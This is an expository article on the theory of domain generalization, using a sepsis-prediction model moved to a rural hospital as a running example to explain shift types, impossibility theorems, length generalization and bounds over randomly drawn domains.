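# Provable generalization to unseen domains from several source domains

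## What domain generalization asks for, and what a verifiable guarantee is

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data from several places or conditions so that it works in a new one that supplied no training data. The places may be forests with camera traps, or a model trained on sketches and paintings may have to work on photographs. As a running example, suppose several large hospitals pool their records to train a model that decides, from lab results and vital signs, whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A small rural hospital that contributed no records wants to use the model. Will it work there, and could anyone prove that in advance?

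*Rural Readiness* (2026), by Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, opens with a version of this case. Hospitals differ in how they collect specimens and in the batches of chemicals they use, and their patients differ in diet, environment and genes, so a model that does well at one medical centre can do noticeably worse at the next. The second centre can train its own model, but as Deng, Ding and colleagues observed in *Representation via Representations* (2020), after hospitals A and B there is always a new hospital C, perhaps a small, isolated one far from any research centre.

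A sepsis model's performance can vary widely between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one commercial model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without, ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each site had already fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, which may explain part of the spread in thresholds. Large differences remained even after this adjustment, which a hospital without its own data cannot make.

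Wong and colleagues sensibly advise every hospital to validate the model locally, but rural hospitals are badly placed to do so. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that hospitals with less money and expertise are less likely to evaluate their models. Still, 56% of rural US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 81% of urban ones, according to Healthcare Dive.

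### Domains, errors and hypotheses

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ of input and label. In the example $x$ is a patient's measurements and $y$ is 1 for sepsis and 0 otherwise, so each hospital is one domain: the mix of patients who come through its doors, with their true diagnoses. The large hospitals, which supply the labelled training data, are the source domains $D_1, \dots, D_k$. The rural hospital is the target domain $D'$. The error of a predictor $h$ on a domain $D$ is the probability that it gives a wrong label:

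$$\text{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

More generally, the error, or risk, is an expected loss, which lets a hospital count a missed case as worse than a false alarm. This matters a lot for rare conditions. At MetroHealth, 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, so a rule that never raises an alert is useless but has an error of only 0.022. Most theorems in this field bound the probability of a wrong label, and a small bound does not guarantee a useful model.

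The learner picks its predictor from a hypothesis class, such as all rules of the form "alert if blood lactate exceeds $c$", or all neural networks of a certain shape. The VC dimension measures how rich the class is, as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The lactate rules have VC dimension 1. For a single patient, some cut-off gives an alert and another gives none, but for two patients, no cut-off gives an alert for the one with less lactate and none for the one with more. Linear rules on $n$ measurements have VC dimension $n+1$.

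The simplest way to learn from several hospitals is to merge their records and choose the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the merged set. This is empirical risk minimization on pooled data, or pooled ERM. It gives every record the same weight, so large hospitals count more than small ones. If one hospital supplies 1,000 of 100,000 records, getting all of them wrong adds only one percentage point to a hypothesis's pooled error.

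### Why ordinary learning theory does not cover the rural hospital

Ordinary learning theory assumes that training data and later data come from the same distribution. Its classic theorem dates from the 1980s, and Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state it in this form. Suppose that some hypothesis in the class $\mathcal{H}$ labels every input correctly, and that the learner sees

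$$m \geq \frac{C \cdot \text{VCdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\epsilon} \log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

examples, where $C$ is a constant. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits all the examples has error at most $\epsilon$ on new data.

The proof uses the fact that a hypothesis with error above $\epsilon$ errs on each training example with probability above $\epsilon$, so it is correct on all $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$. The VC dimension then limits how many essentially different bad hypotheses the data must rule out. This argument requires mistakes to be as likely in training as in use. If a rule fails only on a kind of patient that the large hospitals never see, more patients from those hospitals will not reveal the failure. For pooled ERM, the theorem's guarantee covers only new patients from the same merged population, which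 does not include the rural patient.

Aaronson and colleagues give an example of this failure. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training picture. One hypothesis labels each picture by its animal. Another does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the labels when it is yellow. Both fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent one almost as easily as the other, but the second mislabels every picture with a yellow pixel. Nobody expects a real network to fail like this, but the classic theorem cannot rule it out, and neither can any other theorem without an assumption linking the sources to the targets.

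In *Theory and AI Alignment* (December 2025), Scott Aaronson called for theorems that would explain out-of-distribution generalization (success on data unlike the training data) as VC dimension had explained ordinary generalization. Aaronson considers AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, a problem of this type because a model that behaves well in every test before release must also behave well on prompts unlike any in its training. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute similarly justifies funding such theory because training data determine a model's behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs they contain.

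Domain adaptation is an easier task because the learner has some data from the target during training, usually without labels. For example, the rural hospital might send its patients' measurements without diagnoses, and the engineers would adjust the model to them. In domain generalization, the learner has no data from the target, as Wang, Lan and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021). This harder task is often the realistic one. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues studied, and a developer who wants to sell such a model to another hospital would want some idea of how it will perform there before having any of that hospital's data.

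### How domains differ

A domain's distribution $P(x,y)$ factors as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, the rural patients may be older, but a patient with given measurements is as likely to have sepsis in one place as in the other. The yellow pixel is also a covariate shift, because the pixel doesn't change whether an image shows a cat. A model can fail under covariate shift because the new inputs may lie in regions where the training data didn't force it to be right.

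In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of patients within each label stays the same. Sepsis incidence in the four health systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients everywhere, about 31% of its alerts are real at 7.1% incidence, but only about 12% are at 2.2%. Its error falls slightly, from 0.121 to 0.107, so a bound on the error would not show that the share of real alerts has dropped by more than half. Something similar happened in a 2019 sepsis prediction challenge that the meta-analysis *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* discusses. At a new hospital, the models' AUROC fell only mildly, but they did worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

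Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. If the rural laboratory uses a different reagent, the same reading may correspond to a different concentration in the blood, and so to a different risk. This is the most difficult kind of shift, because what the model learned about that reading at the large hospitals may be false at the rural one. Real hospitals can differ in all these ways at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that "the shift model defines the theorem", meaning that what a theorem can guarantee depends on which differences it allows.

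### Average, high-probability and worst-case guarantees

What a proof guarantees about the rural hospital depends on how the theorem treats the many hospitals where the model might be used. Two of the usual approaches require a meta-distribution $\mathcal{P}$, a probability distribution over domains (here, hospitals) from which both sources and targets are drawn.

An average guarantee bounds the mean error over new domains, $\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mathcal{P}}[\text{err}_D(h)]$. A high-probability guarantee bounds the error on all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of them:

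$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal{P}}[\text{err}_D(h) \leq \tau] \geq 1-\gamma.$$

A worst-case guarantee requires $\text{err}_D(h) \leq \tau$ on every domain in some stated family, and needs no hat.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give an example of two models that have the same average error of 0.25 but distribute it differently across domains. The first makes no errors on three quarters of the domains and is wrong about every patient in the remaining quarter. The second is wrong about 25% of patients in every domain. With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.3, the second model meets even the worst-case guarantee, while the first fails the high-probability guarantee for any $\gamma$ below one quarter. A rural hospital would much rather have the second model, unless it knew that it was one of the domains where the first makes no errors.

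A very low average error limits how many domains can have high error. By Markov's inequality, the share of domains with error above $\tau$ is at most the average divided by $\tau$. If the average is 0.01, at most one domain in thirty has error above 0.3. If the average is 0.25, up to five domains in six could, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. So the distinction matters most when no model in the class is close to perfect, as is usually the case in medicine.

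Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that requiring a guarantee for the worst case makes models too cautious, since the worst domain may hardly ever occur. A model that has to work at every conceivable hospital may have to ignore a measurement that is informative at nearly all of them. They prefer the high-probability version, in which the user chooses what fraction $\gamma$ of domains to leave unprotected, but the rural hospital may be in that fraction. It is easy to confuse $\gamma$ with $\delta$, which also appears in most of these theorems and is the chance that the training data were misleading and the whole guarantee fails. Even when the guarantee holds, a share $\gamma$ of hospitals remains unprotected.

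### Which conditions anyone can check

Every guarantee of this kind has the form "if the sources and the target satisfy a certain condition, then the error on the target is at most a certain amount". Someone deciding whether to use the model at the rural hospital needs the condition to hold, and would like evidence that it does. A condition is verifiable when data can confirm it to a stated confidence. It then matters which domains the data come from and whether the data are labeled.

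Checking some conditions requires only source data. Dwork and colleagues, in the paper on rural readiness, assume that one predictor in the hypothesis class has a small error on every source domain. The hospitals can check this by training a candidate and testing it on held-out patients. With ten hospitals and 1,000 such patients at each, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts all ten measured errors within 0.055 of the true ones with 95% probability. If the worst measured error is 0.04, the condition holds with 0.1 as the bound on error. However, the theorem's conclusion is weaker, because it only compares the model on the target with the worst predictor that does well on the sources.

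More often, source data can refute a condition but not confirm it. One such condition is that the relation between input and label is the same in every hospital. Data from two hospitals can refute this if the relation clearly differs between them. Finding the same relation in ten hospitals is encouraging, but an eleventh could still differ.

Other conditions need inputs from the target, though no labels. A well-known bound from domain adaptation, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, is useful here because its three terms need different data:

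$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) \leq \text{err}_D(h) + d(D, D') + \lambda.$$

Labelled source data are enough to estimate $\text{err}_D(h)$. The divergence $d$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of hypotheses, between how often the two disagree on source patients and how often they disagree on target patients. Estimating it requires only predictions, so the rural hospital can send measurements without diagnoses, but it may have to send many. With a hypothesis class of VC dimension 10 and 10,000 patients from each domain, the bound's allowance for sampling error is about 0.57 at 95% confidence, which is already higher than the error rate of random guessing. A million patients from each domain reduce it to about 0.07, but few rural hospitals have that many, so the hospital may be unable to check a condition that is verifiable in principle.

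The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any one hypothesis reaches on source and target together, and nobody can estimate it without labels from the target. If a rural hospital's patients had exactly the same measurements as those at the source but every diagnosis were reversed, the unlabelled data would match and the divergence would be zero. But every hypothesis would be right on the target exactly where it was wrong on the source, so its two errors would add up to 1, giving $\lambda = 1$. A complete reversal is unrealistic, but milder versions, such as the changed reagent, are also undetectable in unlabelled data.

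Eastwood and colleagues object that assumptions limiting the types of shift are "often difficult to justify and impossible to test", and instead assume that domains are drawn from a meta-distribution. That assumption has a similar problem. No amount of data from large hospitals can show that a rural hospital was drawn from the same meta-distribution, and there is some reason to doubt that it was, since the source hospitals were chosen because they are large and have a lot of data.

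Labels from the target would settle such questions, but they would also make the theorem much less necessary. With 1,000 diagnosed patients of its own, the rural hospital could measure the model's error directly, to within about 0.043 at 95% confidence, without relying on the theorem's assumptions. Until target labels are available, support for a condition that only they can confirm has to come from physiology, knowledge of how the laboratory works, or how earlier models performed at new hospitals.

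## Why no guarantee is possible without an assumption linking sources to targets

Suppose that the rural hospital has a blood analyser that no source hospital owns, and that every patient's record names the analyser. Consider two rules for who has sepsis. Rule $g$ extends the pattern at the large hospitals to everyone. Rule $g'$ does the same, except that it reverses the diagnosis whenever the record names the rural analyser. The large hospitals' data fit both rules perfectly, so a learner gets the same training set whichever rule is true, and it produces the same predictor $h$. For each rural patient, $h$ is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its two errors on the rural hospital add up to one:

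$$\text{err}_{g}(h) + \text{err}_{g'}(h) = 1.$$

So in at least one of these two possible worlds, the error is at least one half, no better than tossing a coin.

More source data would not help the learner tell the two worlds apart. Another million patients from the large hospitals would look the same in both, and so would a thousand more source hospitals, unless one of them had the rural analyser. Unlabelled rural records don't help either, because the worlds differ only in the diagnoses. Making random choices doesn't help the learner, since its expected errors in the two worlds still add up to one.

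In each world, a single rule labels every patient, so the hospitals differ only by covariate shift. Proving that the relation between measurements and sepsis is the same in all hospitals would therefore still not give the rural hospital a guarantee.

The two rules need to disagree on only some target inputs. If they disagree on 10% of rural patients, a predictor's errors under the two rules add up to at least 0.1, so one of them is at least 0.05. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) proves a general version for any class of three or more predictors on infinitely many possible inputs. For any target distribution that gives every input some probability, it constructs a source distribution under which every learner, with any number of examples, has at least an even chance of exceeding some fixed error in one of two worlds. The source can produce infinitely many different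 inputs, as long as the two rules agree on all of them.

Source examples on which the rules disagree can show which rule is correct. Yang and colleagues also show that if the source gives every input some probability and the class has only $M$ predictors, the chance that $n$ source examples fail to identify the true one is at most $M(M-1)(1-\alpha)^n$. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, over all pairs of predictors, that a source example falls where the two disagree. With ten predictors and $\alpha = 0.01$, 746 patients are enough for 95% confidence. If one pair disagrees only on a kind of patient that makes up one in 10,000, the number rises to about 75,000.

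### Which assumptions are not enough

The best-known impossibility theorems concern domain adaptation, but they apply with even more force to domain generalization, where the learner has no target data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence $d$ between the source and target inputs, and a small $\lambda$, meaning that some hypothesis does well on both domains. It proves that covariate shift together with either of the other two is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation.

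Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough even together, as the lactate rules show. Suppose readings run from 0.01 to 20.00, and the source analysers report only readings with an odd last digit, while the rural analyser reports only readings with an even one. All 1,000 readings of each kind are equally likely. Two lactate rules disagree on the patients between their cut-offs, and any such range contains almost equally many odd and even readings, so the divergence is only 0.001. Now suppose that no source patient has sepsis, and that at the rural hospital either everyone has it or no one does. In both cases some lactate rule is perfect at the rural hospital (always alert, or never alert), but the learner cannot tell which to use. If everyone there has sepsis, $\lambda$ is 0.999, and if no one does, it is zero.

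The construction for covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ puts the rural patients where the sources have few. Suppose that the source patients with sepsis are exactly those between the 97th and 99th percentiles of lactate, and that every rural patient has a reading in the top percentile. The rural readings again have an even last digit, while the source readings have an odd one. If no rural patient has sepsis, the rule that never alerts is wrong about 2% of source patients and no rural ones. If every rural patient has sepsis, alerting above the 97th percentile is wrong about 1% of source patients and no rural ones. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.02 in both cases. The training data are identical, so the learner again has an error of at least one half in one of the two cases. The divergence is large here, at 0.99.

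The remaining pair, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$, does suffice even without covariate shift, because the domain adaptation bound then ensures that the target error is not much larger than the source error. But estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, so no sufficient combination of these three assumptions can be verified from source data and unlabelled target data.

This also limits what clever algorithms can do. A common technique reweights the source data so that patients who resemble the target's count for more. In the percentile example, ordinary training picks the rule that alerts above the 97th percentile. Reweighting makes the top percentile dominate, and since no source patient there has sepsis, the learner switches to never alerting. This reduces the error from 1 to 0 if the rural patients are healthy, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are septic. Ben-David and colleagues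 used nearly the same pair of cases to argue that reweighting cannot be trusted without further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that training a network until it represents source and target inputs similarly cannot create labels where the sources have no information.

The odd and even digits may look like a trick, since they keep source and target patients entirely separate. Ben-David and colleagues point out that one could give each missing reading a tiny probability at the sources without changing much, because a realistic sample would rarely contain it. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, went further and assumed substantial overlap. In their theorem every input is at least half as likely at the source as at the target, the labelling rule is the same in both, and the learner has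 only two predictors to choose from, "always 1" and "always 0", one of which is perfect on the target. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ from $s$ labelled source examples and $t$ unlabelled target examples if

$$s + t < \sqrt{(1 - 2(\epsilon+\delta))\,|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs and $\epsilon+\delta$ is below one half. With 40 yes-or-no findings per patient there are about 1.1 trillion possible records, and reaching 10% error with 90% confidence takes at least 812,000 examples. With 60 findings it takes at least 832 million.

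The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem. Suppose half of all possible records, following no pattern, indicate sepsis. Source patients can have any record, but rural patients' records all come from either the septic half or the other half, so either all rural patients are septic or none are. The learner can tell which only when the same record appears in both samples, and a match becomes likely once the samples have about $\sqrt{|X|}$ records. A diagnosis for a single rural patient would also be enough to tell.

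Real diagnoses follow patterns, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) also gives a version of the result in which the labelling rule must be smooth, and the required sample still grows exponentially with the number of measurements. A predictor that is nearly perfect on the source does help. If every input is at least half as likely at the source as at the target, the target error is at most twice the source error (Ben-David, 2012, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*). This bound is useless in the birthday example, because both available predictors are wrong about half of the source patients.

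Another theorem in the survey by Redko and colleagues is especially relevant to domain generalization because its learner has no target data. For example, sepsis can cause a fever or an abnormally low temperature. Suppose that a third of source patients are feverish, a third are cold and a third have a normal temperature, and that only those with a normal temperature are free of sepsis. The learner must produce a rule that alerts either above or below a single cut-off. Half of the patients at a rural target hospital have a normal temperature, and the other half are either all feverish or all cold. For each kind of rural hospital, some single-cut-off rule makes no errors, but no such rule is right about all three groups of patients, so every rule has an error of at least one half at one kind of hospital.

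This time the sources contain every kind of patient and show the correct diagnosis for each, but the class has no universal predictor, meaning one rule that works at both possible targets. A learner would succeed at either target if it could use two cut-offs, or if it had unlabelled rural records, which would show whether the patients there are feverish or cold.

### Learning a rule exactly

Yang and colleagues ask what is possible when the learner sees every label in a growing region of inputs, without noise, instead of the random samples considered so far. Their "domains" are regions of inputs, not probability distributions. The set of all inputs is countably infinite, such as all statements of the form $a+b=c$, which the true rule labels as correct or incorrect. A hierarchy is a sequence of finite regions $X_1 \subset X_2 \subset \dots$ that eventually takes in every input. At level $n$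 the learner sees all the labels in $X_n$. It has succeeded by level $n$ if its output is correct on every input, seen or unseen, at that level and all later ones.

How many levels does it need? The answer depends on whether one number must work for every true rule, for every hierarchy, or for both. Yang and colleagues determined exactly when each goal is achievable:

| The number of levels may depend on | Achievable exactly when |
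|---|---|
| the true rule and the hierarchy | the hypothesis class is countable |
| the hierarchy, but not the true rule | the hypothesis class is finite |
| the true rule, but not the hierarchy | the set of inputs is finite |
| neither | the set of inputs is finite |

The last two rows assume that the class contains more than two rules. If it contains only a rule and its exact opposite, for instance, any single label is enough to tell which one is correct.

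For a countable class, the learner lists the rules as $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and always outputs the first one that fits the labels so far. If $h_m$ is true, each of the $m-1$ rules before it is wrong somewhere, and the growing regions eventually reach all of those places. Conversely, a successful learner must output each rule in the class in response to some finite set of labelled inputs. It outputs only one rule for each set, and there are only countably many such sets, so the class must be countable.

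This covers every rule that a computer program can express, but the promise is weak because it may be impossible to tell when the learner has succeeded. For example, a class might contain the rule "always 0" and, for each input, the rule that gives 1 on that input only. If "always 0" is true, a learner that lists it first is right from the start, yet at every level infinitely many other rules still fit. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) notes that the necessary level may be so high that the learner seems never to generalize in experiments.

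If the class is finite, it has finitely many pairs of rules, and each pair differs on some input, so every hierarchy has a level where the labels distinguish all the rules. Conversely, if one level $N$ suffices for every rule, no two rules agree on all of $X_N$. Since $X_N$ can be labeled in only $2^{|X_N|}$ ways, the class has at most that many rules.

Now suppose that the number of levels must not depend on the hierarchy. If two rules agree on infinitely many inputs, a hierarchy can begin with any number of those inputs, and the learner cannot tell the rules apart until they run out. So any two rules can agree on only finitely many inputs. But among any three rules, at least two agree on each input, because there are only two labels. Every input therefore belongs to one of three finite sets, one for each pair of rules, so there can be only finitely many inputs.

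The same argument gives what Yang and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. For any class of more than two rules on infinitely many inputs, and any number $M$, one can choose $M$ training inputs so that no learner can identify every rule in the class from their labels. Older no-free-lunch theorems rule out learning when the hypothesis class is unrestricted. Here the class can have as few as three members, and the obstacle is the split between training and test inputs. A guarantee therefore depends on both the hypothesis class and the split, and a small VC dimension or a small number of hypotheses is not enough by itself.

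Allowing a small error changes little. Yang and colleagues show that for any test distribution that gives every input some probability, there is a fixed level of error that some hierarchy can force on the learner for arbitrarily long. For one fixed hierarchy, a guarantee is easy because a learner that fits everything it has seen can be wrong only on unseen inputs. If 99% of test inputs lie in the observed region, its error is at most 1%, but this does not limit its error within the other 1%, which is what domain generalization is about.

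### Training on five digits and testing on six

Addition is a convenient test of these ideas because we know the true rule. Language models can fit all the five-digit sums in their training data and still fail on six-digit ones. Success on lengths not seen in training is called length generalization, and here the hierarchy orders inputs by length.

Five-digit data alone cannot rule out a checker that is right about sums of up to five digits and rejects everything longer. A guarantee needs an assumption that excludes this checker, and the theorems use a limit on complexity. For example, the checker could be a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sum column by column, from the units upwards, and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. (Leading zeros give all three numbers the same length.) Checking addition takes three states: no carry, carry, and mistake found. The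 faulty checker needs eleven because it must also track how many columns it has read.

Yang and colleagues quote a bound from *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that, for automata with at most $q$ states, the labels of all inputs up to length $2q-2$ determine the rule at every length. If the learner considers only automata with up to three states, the labels of all sums of up to four columns are enough for it to be right on sums of any length, whether six digits or six million. If it allows eleven states, five columns are too few, because the faulty checker also fits them, and the bound rises to 20.

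Similar results exist for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer inputs. The proof treats the comparison of the two networks as a finite automaton, so if some long input leads to a disagreement, a short one does too.

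For richer classes, such as programs in C-RASP, a programming language whose programs translate into transformers, the required length can be very large or impossible to compute. According to Yang and colleagues, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no computable bound exists for the full language, and that for a restricted version the required length grows exponentially with the program's complexity.

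A length-generalization bound guarantees that the learned rule is correct at every length if the true rule is in the class, the training data include every input up to the stated length, and the learner returns a rule in the class that fits them all. The bound does not show whether the usual training method, gradient descent on a limited sample, would find such a rule.

The guarantee also covers only length. Compare correct addition with a rule that adds each column separately and ignores carries. On the length hierarchy, one-digit sums are enough to distinguish them, since $5+5$ needs a carry. But the two rules agree on all of the infinitely many sums without carries. A learner that has seen a billion carry-free sums, some a thousand digits long, still cannot tell which rule is true. Both rules need at most three states, so the class and its complexity are unchanged, and only the order of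 the data differs. For the same reason, a bound for length does not apply to training on short chains of reasoning and testing on long ones, or to training on easy theorems and testing on hard ones. Yang and colleagues prove that for any infinite class, with any measure of complexity that allows finitely many rules at each level, some ordering makes the required amount of data grow faster than any rate chosen in advance.

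### Real targets are not adversarial

Ben-David and colleagues' theorems concern the worst case, and a typical target may be much easier. Real targets, such as a rural hospital, are not chosen to make a learner fail. The last digit of a lactate reading does not cause sepsis, and a new analyser does not reverse diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that domain adaptation clearly works in practice.

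This is a good reason to expect better results than one half, but "the target is not adversarial" is itself an assumption about how sources and targets are related, and a proof can use it only once it is stated precisely. One way to do this is to assume that the source, the target and the labelling rule are drawn together from a known distribution, as Dong, Liu and Mao do in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025). They prove that the uncertainty about target labels that remains after the learner has seen its data sets a lower limit on every learner's error.

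In the analyser example, suppose we assume that the world with reversed diagnoses has a probability of 1%. Under that assumption, a learner that ignores this possibility and follows $g$ has an average error of 0.01. If the probability is really 30%, the average error is 0.3. No amount of source data or unlabelled rural data can correct the assumed probability, because those data are equally likely in both worlds.

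Ben-David and colleagues suggest that an assumption should be mathematically precise, strong enough to support a proof, and stated so that an expert in the subject can judge whether it holds. A doctor can say whether a new analyser is likely to change what a reading means, but would find it much harder to say whether $\lambda$ is below 0.02. Someone unwilling to make such an assumption can still test the model on target data, or adopt only the competitive goal of doing about as well on the target as the worst predictor that succeeds on the sources.

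## Targets drawn at random from the same population of domains as the sources

A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them because the thousand are a random sample. The same reasoning works for hospitals if the source hospitals and the rural hospital are independent random draws from one population. Blanchard, Lee and Scott brought this assumption into domain generalization in 2011, adapting a model that Baxter proposed in the late 1990s for learning related tasks. In symbols, the source domains $D_1, \dots, D_k$ and the target $D'$ are independent draws from a meta-distribution $\mathcal{P}$, and the learner sees $m$ labelled patients from each source.

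The assumption puts no limit on how two hospitals may differ. The inputs, the frequency of sepsis and the meaning of a reading can all change, and a hospital may even have the analyser that reverses every diagnosis. But if one hospital in ten has that analyser, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 random source hospitals has it. If only one in a thousand has it, the rural hospital is unlikely to have it. With only three source hospitals, there is a 73% chance that none has an analyser found in one hospital in ten, however many patients they supply, so the strength of these guarantees depends mainly on the number of source domains.

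### Predictors that also see the target's unlabelled inputs

Blanchard, Lee and Scott were motivated by a problem in blood testing. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample, and a pathologist has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells before diagnosing leukaemia. Each patient is a domain, and each cell is an input with a label. The measurements for each cell type vary somewhat between patients, so no fixed boundary works for everyone. A pathologist has no labels from a new patient, but can draw the boundary by hand after looking at scatter plots of the cells.

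*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) gives the full version of a method that imitates this. Its predictor is a function $f(P_X, x)$ of the distribution $P_X$ of unlabelled inputs in the domain and the single input $x$ that needs a label. Suppose that each hospital's analyser adds its own constant error to lactate readings, and that patients have sepsis exactly when their true lactate is above 4. A reading of 4.5 means sepsis at some hospitals and not at others, so no single cut-off is right everywhere. But if true lactate averages 2 at every hospital, each hospital's constant error is its average reading minus 2, so the rule "alert if the reading is more than 2 above the hospital's average" makes no mistakes at any hospital.

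Blanchard and colleagues prove that this works whenever a domain's input distribution determines its relation between inputs and labels. The best function $f$ then does as well on almost every domain as the best predictor for that domain alone. The condition can easily fail. An average reading of 3 could come from an analyser that reads 1 too high, in which case the cut-off should be 5, or from sicker patients, in which case it should be 4. If the readings have the same distribution in both cases, no unlabelled data can tell them apart, and the best $f$ depends on which case is more common in the population. Labelled source data cannot confirm the condition, but can refute it if two hospitals with matching input distributions have different relations between inputs and labels.

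The method learns $f$ with kernels, which are measures of similarity. A kernel predictor labels a new patient by a weighted vote of the training patients, in which similar patients count for more. The similarity of two patients is the similarity of their measurements multiplied by the similarity of their hospitals' input distributions. The method computes the second factor by comparing every patient at one hospital with every patient at the other. If all hospitals counted as equally similar, the method would reduce to training on pooled data. If each hospital counted as similar only to itself, the method would produce $k$ separate models, none of which would apply to a new hospital.

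For predictors of limited complexity and Gaussian kernels, Blanchard and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error on new domains differs from the average error on the source data by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k + \log(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{k}}.$$

The first term arises because the learner estimates each hospital's input distribution from only $m$ patients, and adding hospitals does not reduce it. The other two terms come from the limited number of hospitals, so they remain even with more patients per hospital. If the number of hospitals and the number of patients per hospital both grow at suitable rates, the method's average error approaches the lowest that any function of $P_X$ and $x$ can reach.

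Such a predictor is trained before the target appears, but it needs a batch of unlabelled target records at the time of use. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore places the approach between domain generalization and domain adaptation, and notes that earlier work left open when it helps and how to detect its failures. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) reuses the same analysis to prove guarantees for another method, DICA. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) allows the predictor to use any information about the domain that is available at the time of use, such as the input distribution or the make of a hospital's analyser.

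### Bounds on the average error over new domains

Most models label a patient without looking at the hospital's other patients. For these, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the average error over new domains, $\overline{\text{err}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mathcal{P}}[\text{err}_D(h)]$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

$$\overline{\text{err}}(h) \leq \widehat{\text{err}}(h) + 2\mathcal{R}_{km} + 2\mathcal{R}_{k} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2km}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

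Here $\widehat{\text{err}}(h)$ is the average error on the source data. The two terms with $\mathcal{R}$ measure how easily the class can overfit, the first to the patients and the second to the hospitals. The last two terms allow for unlucky samples of patients and of hospitals.

$\mathcal{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Take $N$ records and toss a fair coin for each, so that $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Then look for the hypothesis whose mistakes best match the coins, with mistakes where the coin gave $+1$ and correct labels where it gave $-1$. The complexity is the average success of this search:

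$$\mathcal{R}_N = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\max_{h} \big(\sigma_1 e_1(h) + \dots + \sigma_N e_N(h)\big)\Big],$$

where $e_i(h)$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ mislabels record $i$ and 0 if it does not.

A class with a single hypothesis has complexity zero, since its mistakes match the coins only by chance. A class that can produce every pattern of mistakes has complexity one half, which makes $2\mathcal{R}_N$ equal to 1 and the bound useless.

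$\mathcal{R}_{km}$ uses all the records, so it is small when there are many patients. $\mathcal{R}_k$ uses only one record from each hospital, so for typical classes it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, however many patients each hospital supplies. For the lactate rules with three hospitals, $\mathcal{R}_k$ is exactly one third when the three patients, one from each hospital, have different readings, so even this simple class adds 0.67 to the bound.

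The proof first uses ordinary learning theory to relate the measured errors at the source hospitals to the true errors there. It then relates these hospitals to the population by comparing them with a second random set of $k$ hospitals. Both sets come from the same population, so swapping hospitals between them by coin toss makes no difference on average. Replacing each hospital with one random patient then gives $\mathcal{R}_k$.

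The last term is the most damaging one. At $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 90% confidence in the whole bound, and with three source domains, the usual number in image benchmarks, it is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{6}} \approx 2.35.$$

An error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for any training data. The term falls below 1 with 17 domains, but it takes about 1,660 to bring it below 0.1. These numbers are large partly because the proof is loose. The factor of 3 appears because the bound uses a complexity computed from the sample. Using the expected complexity instead reduces the factor to 1, and 185 domains then bring the term below 0.1, which is still far more domains than most data sets contain.

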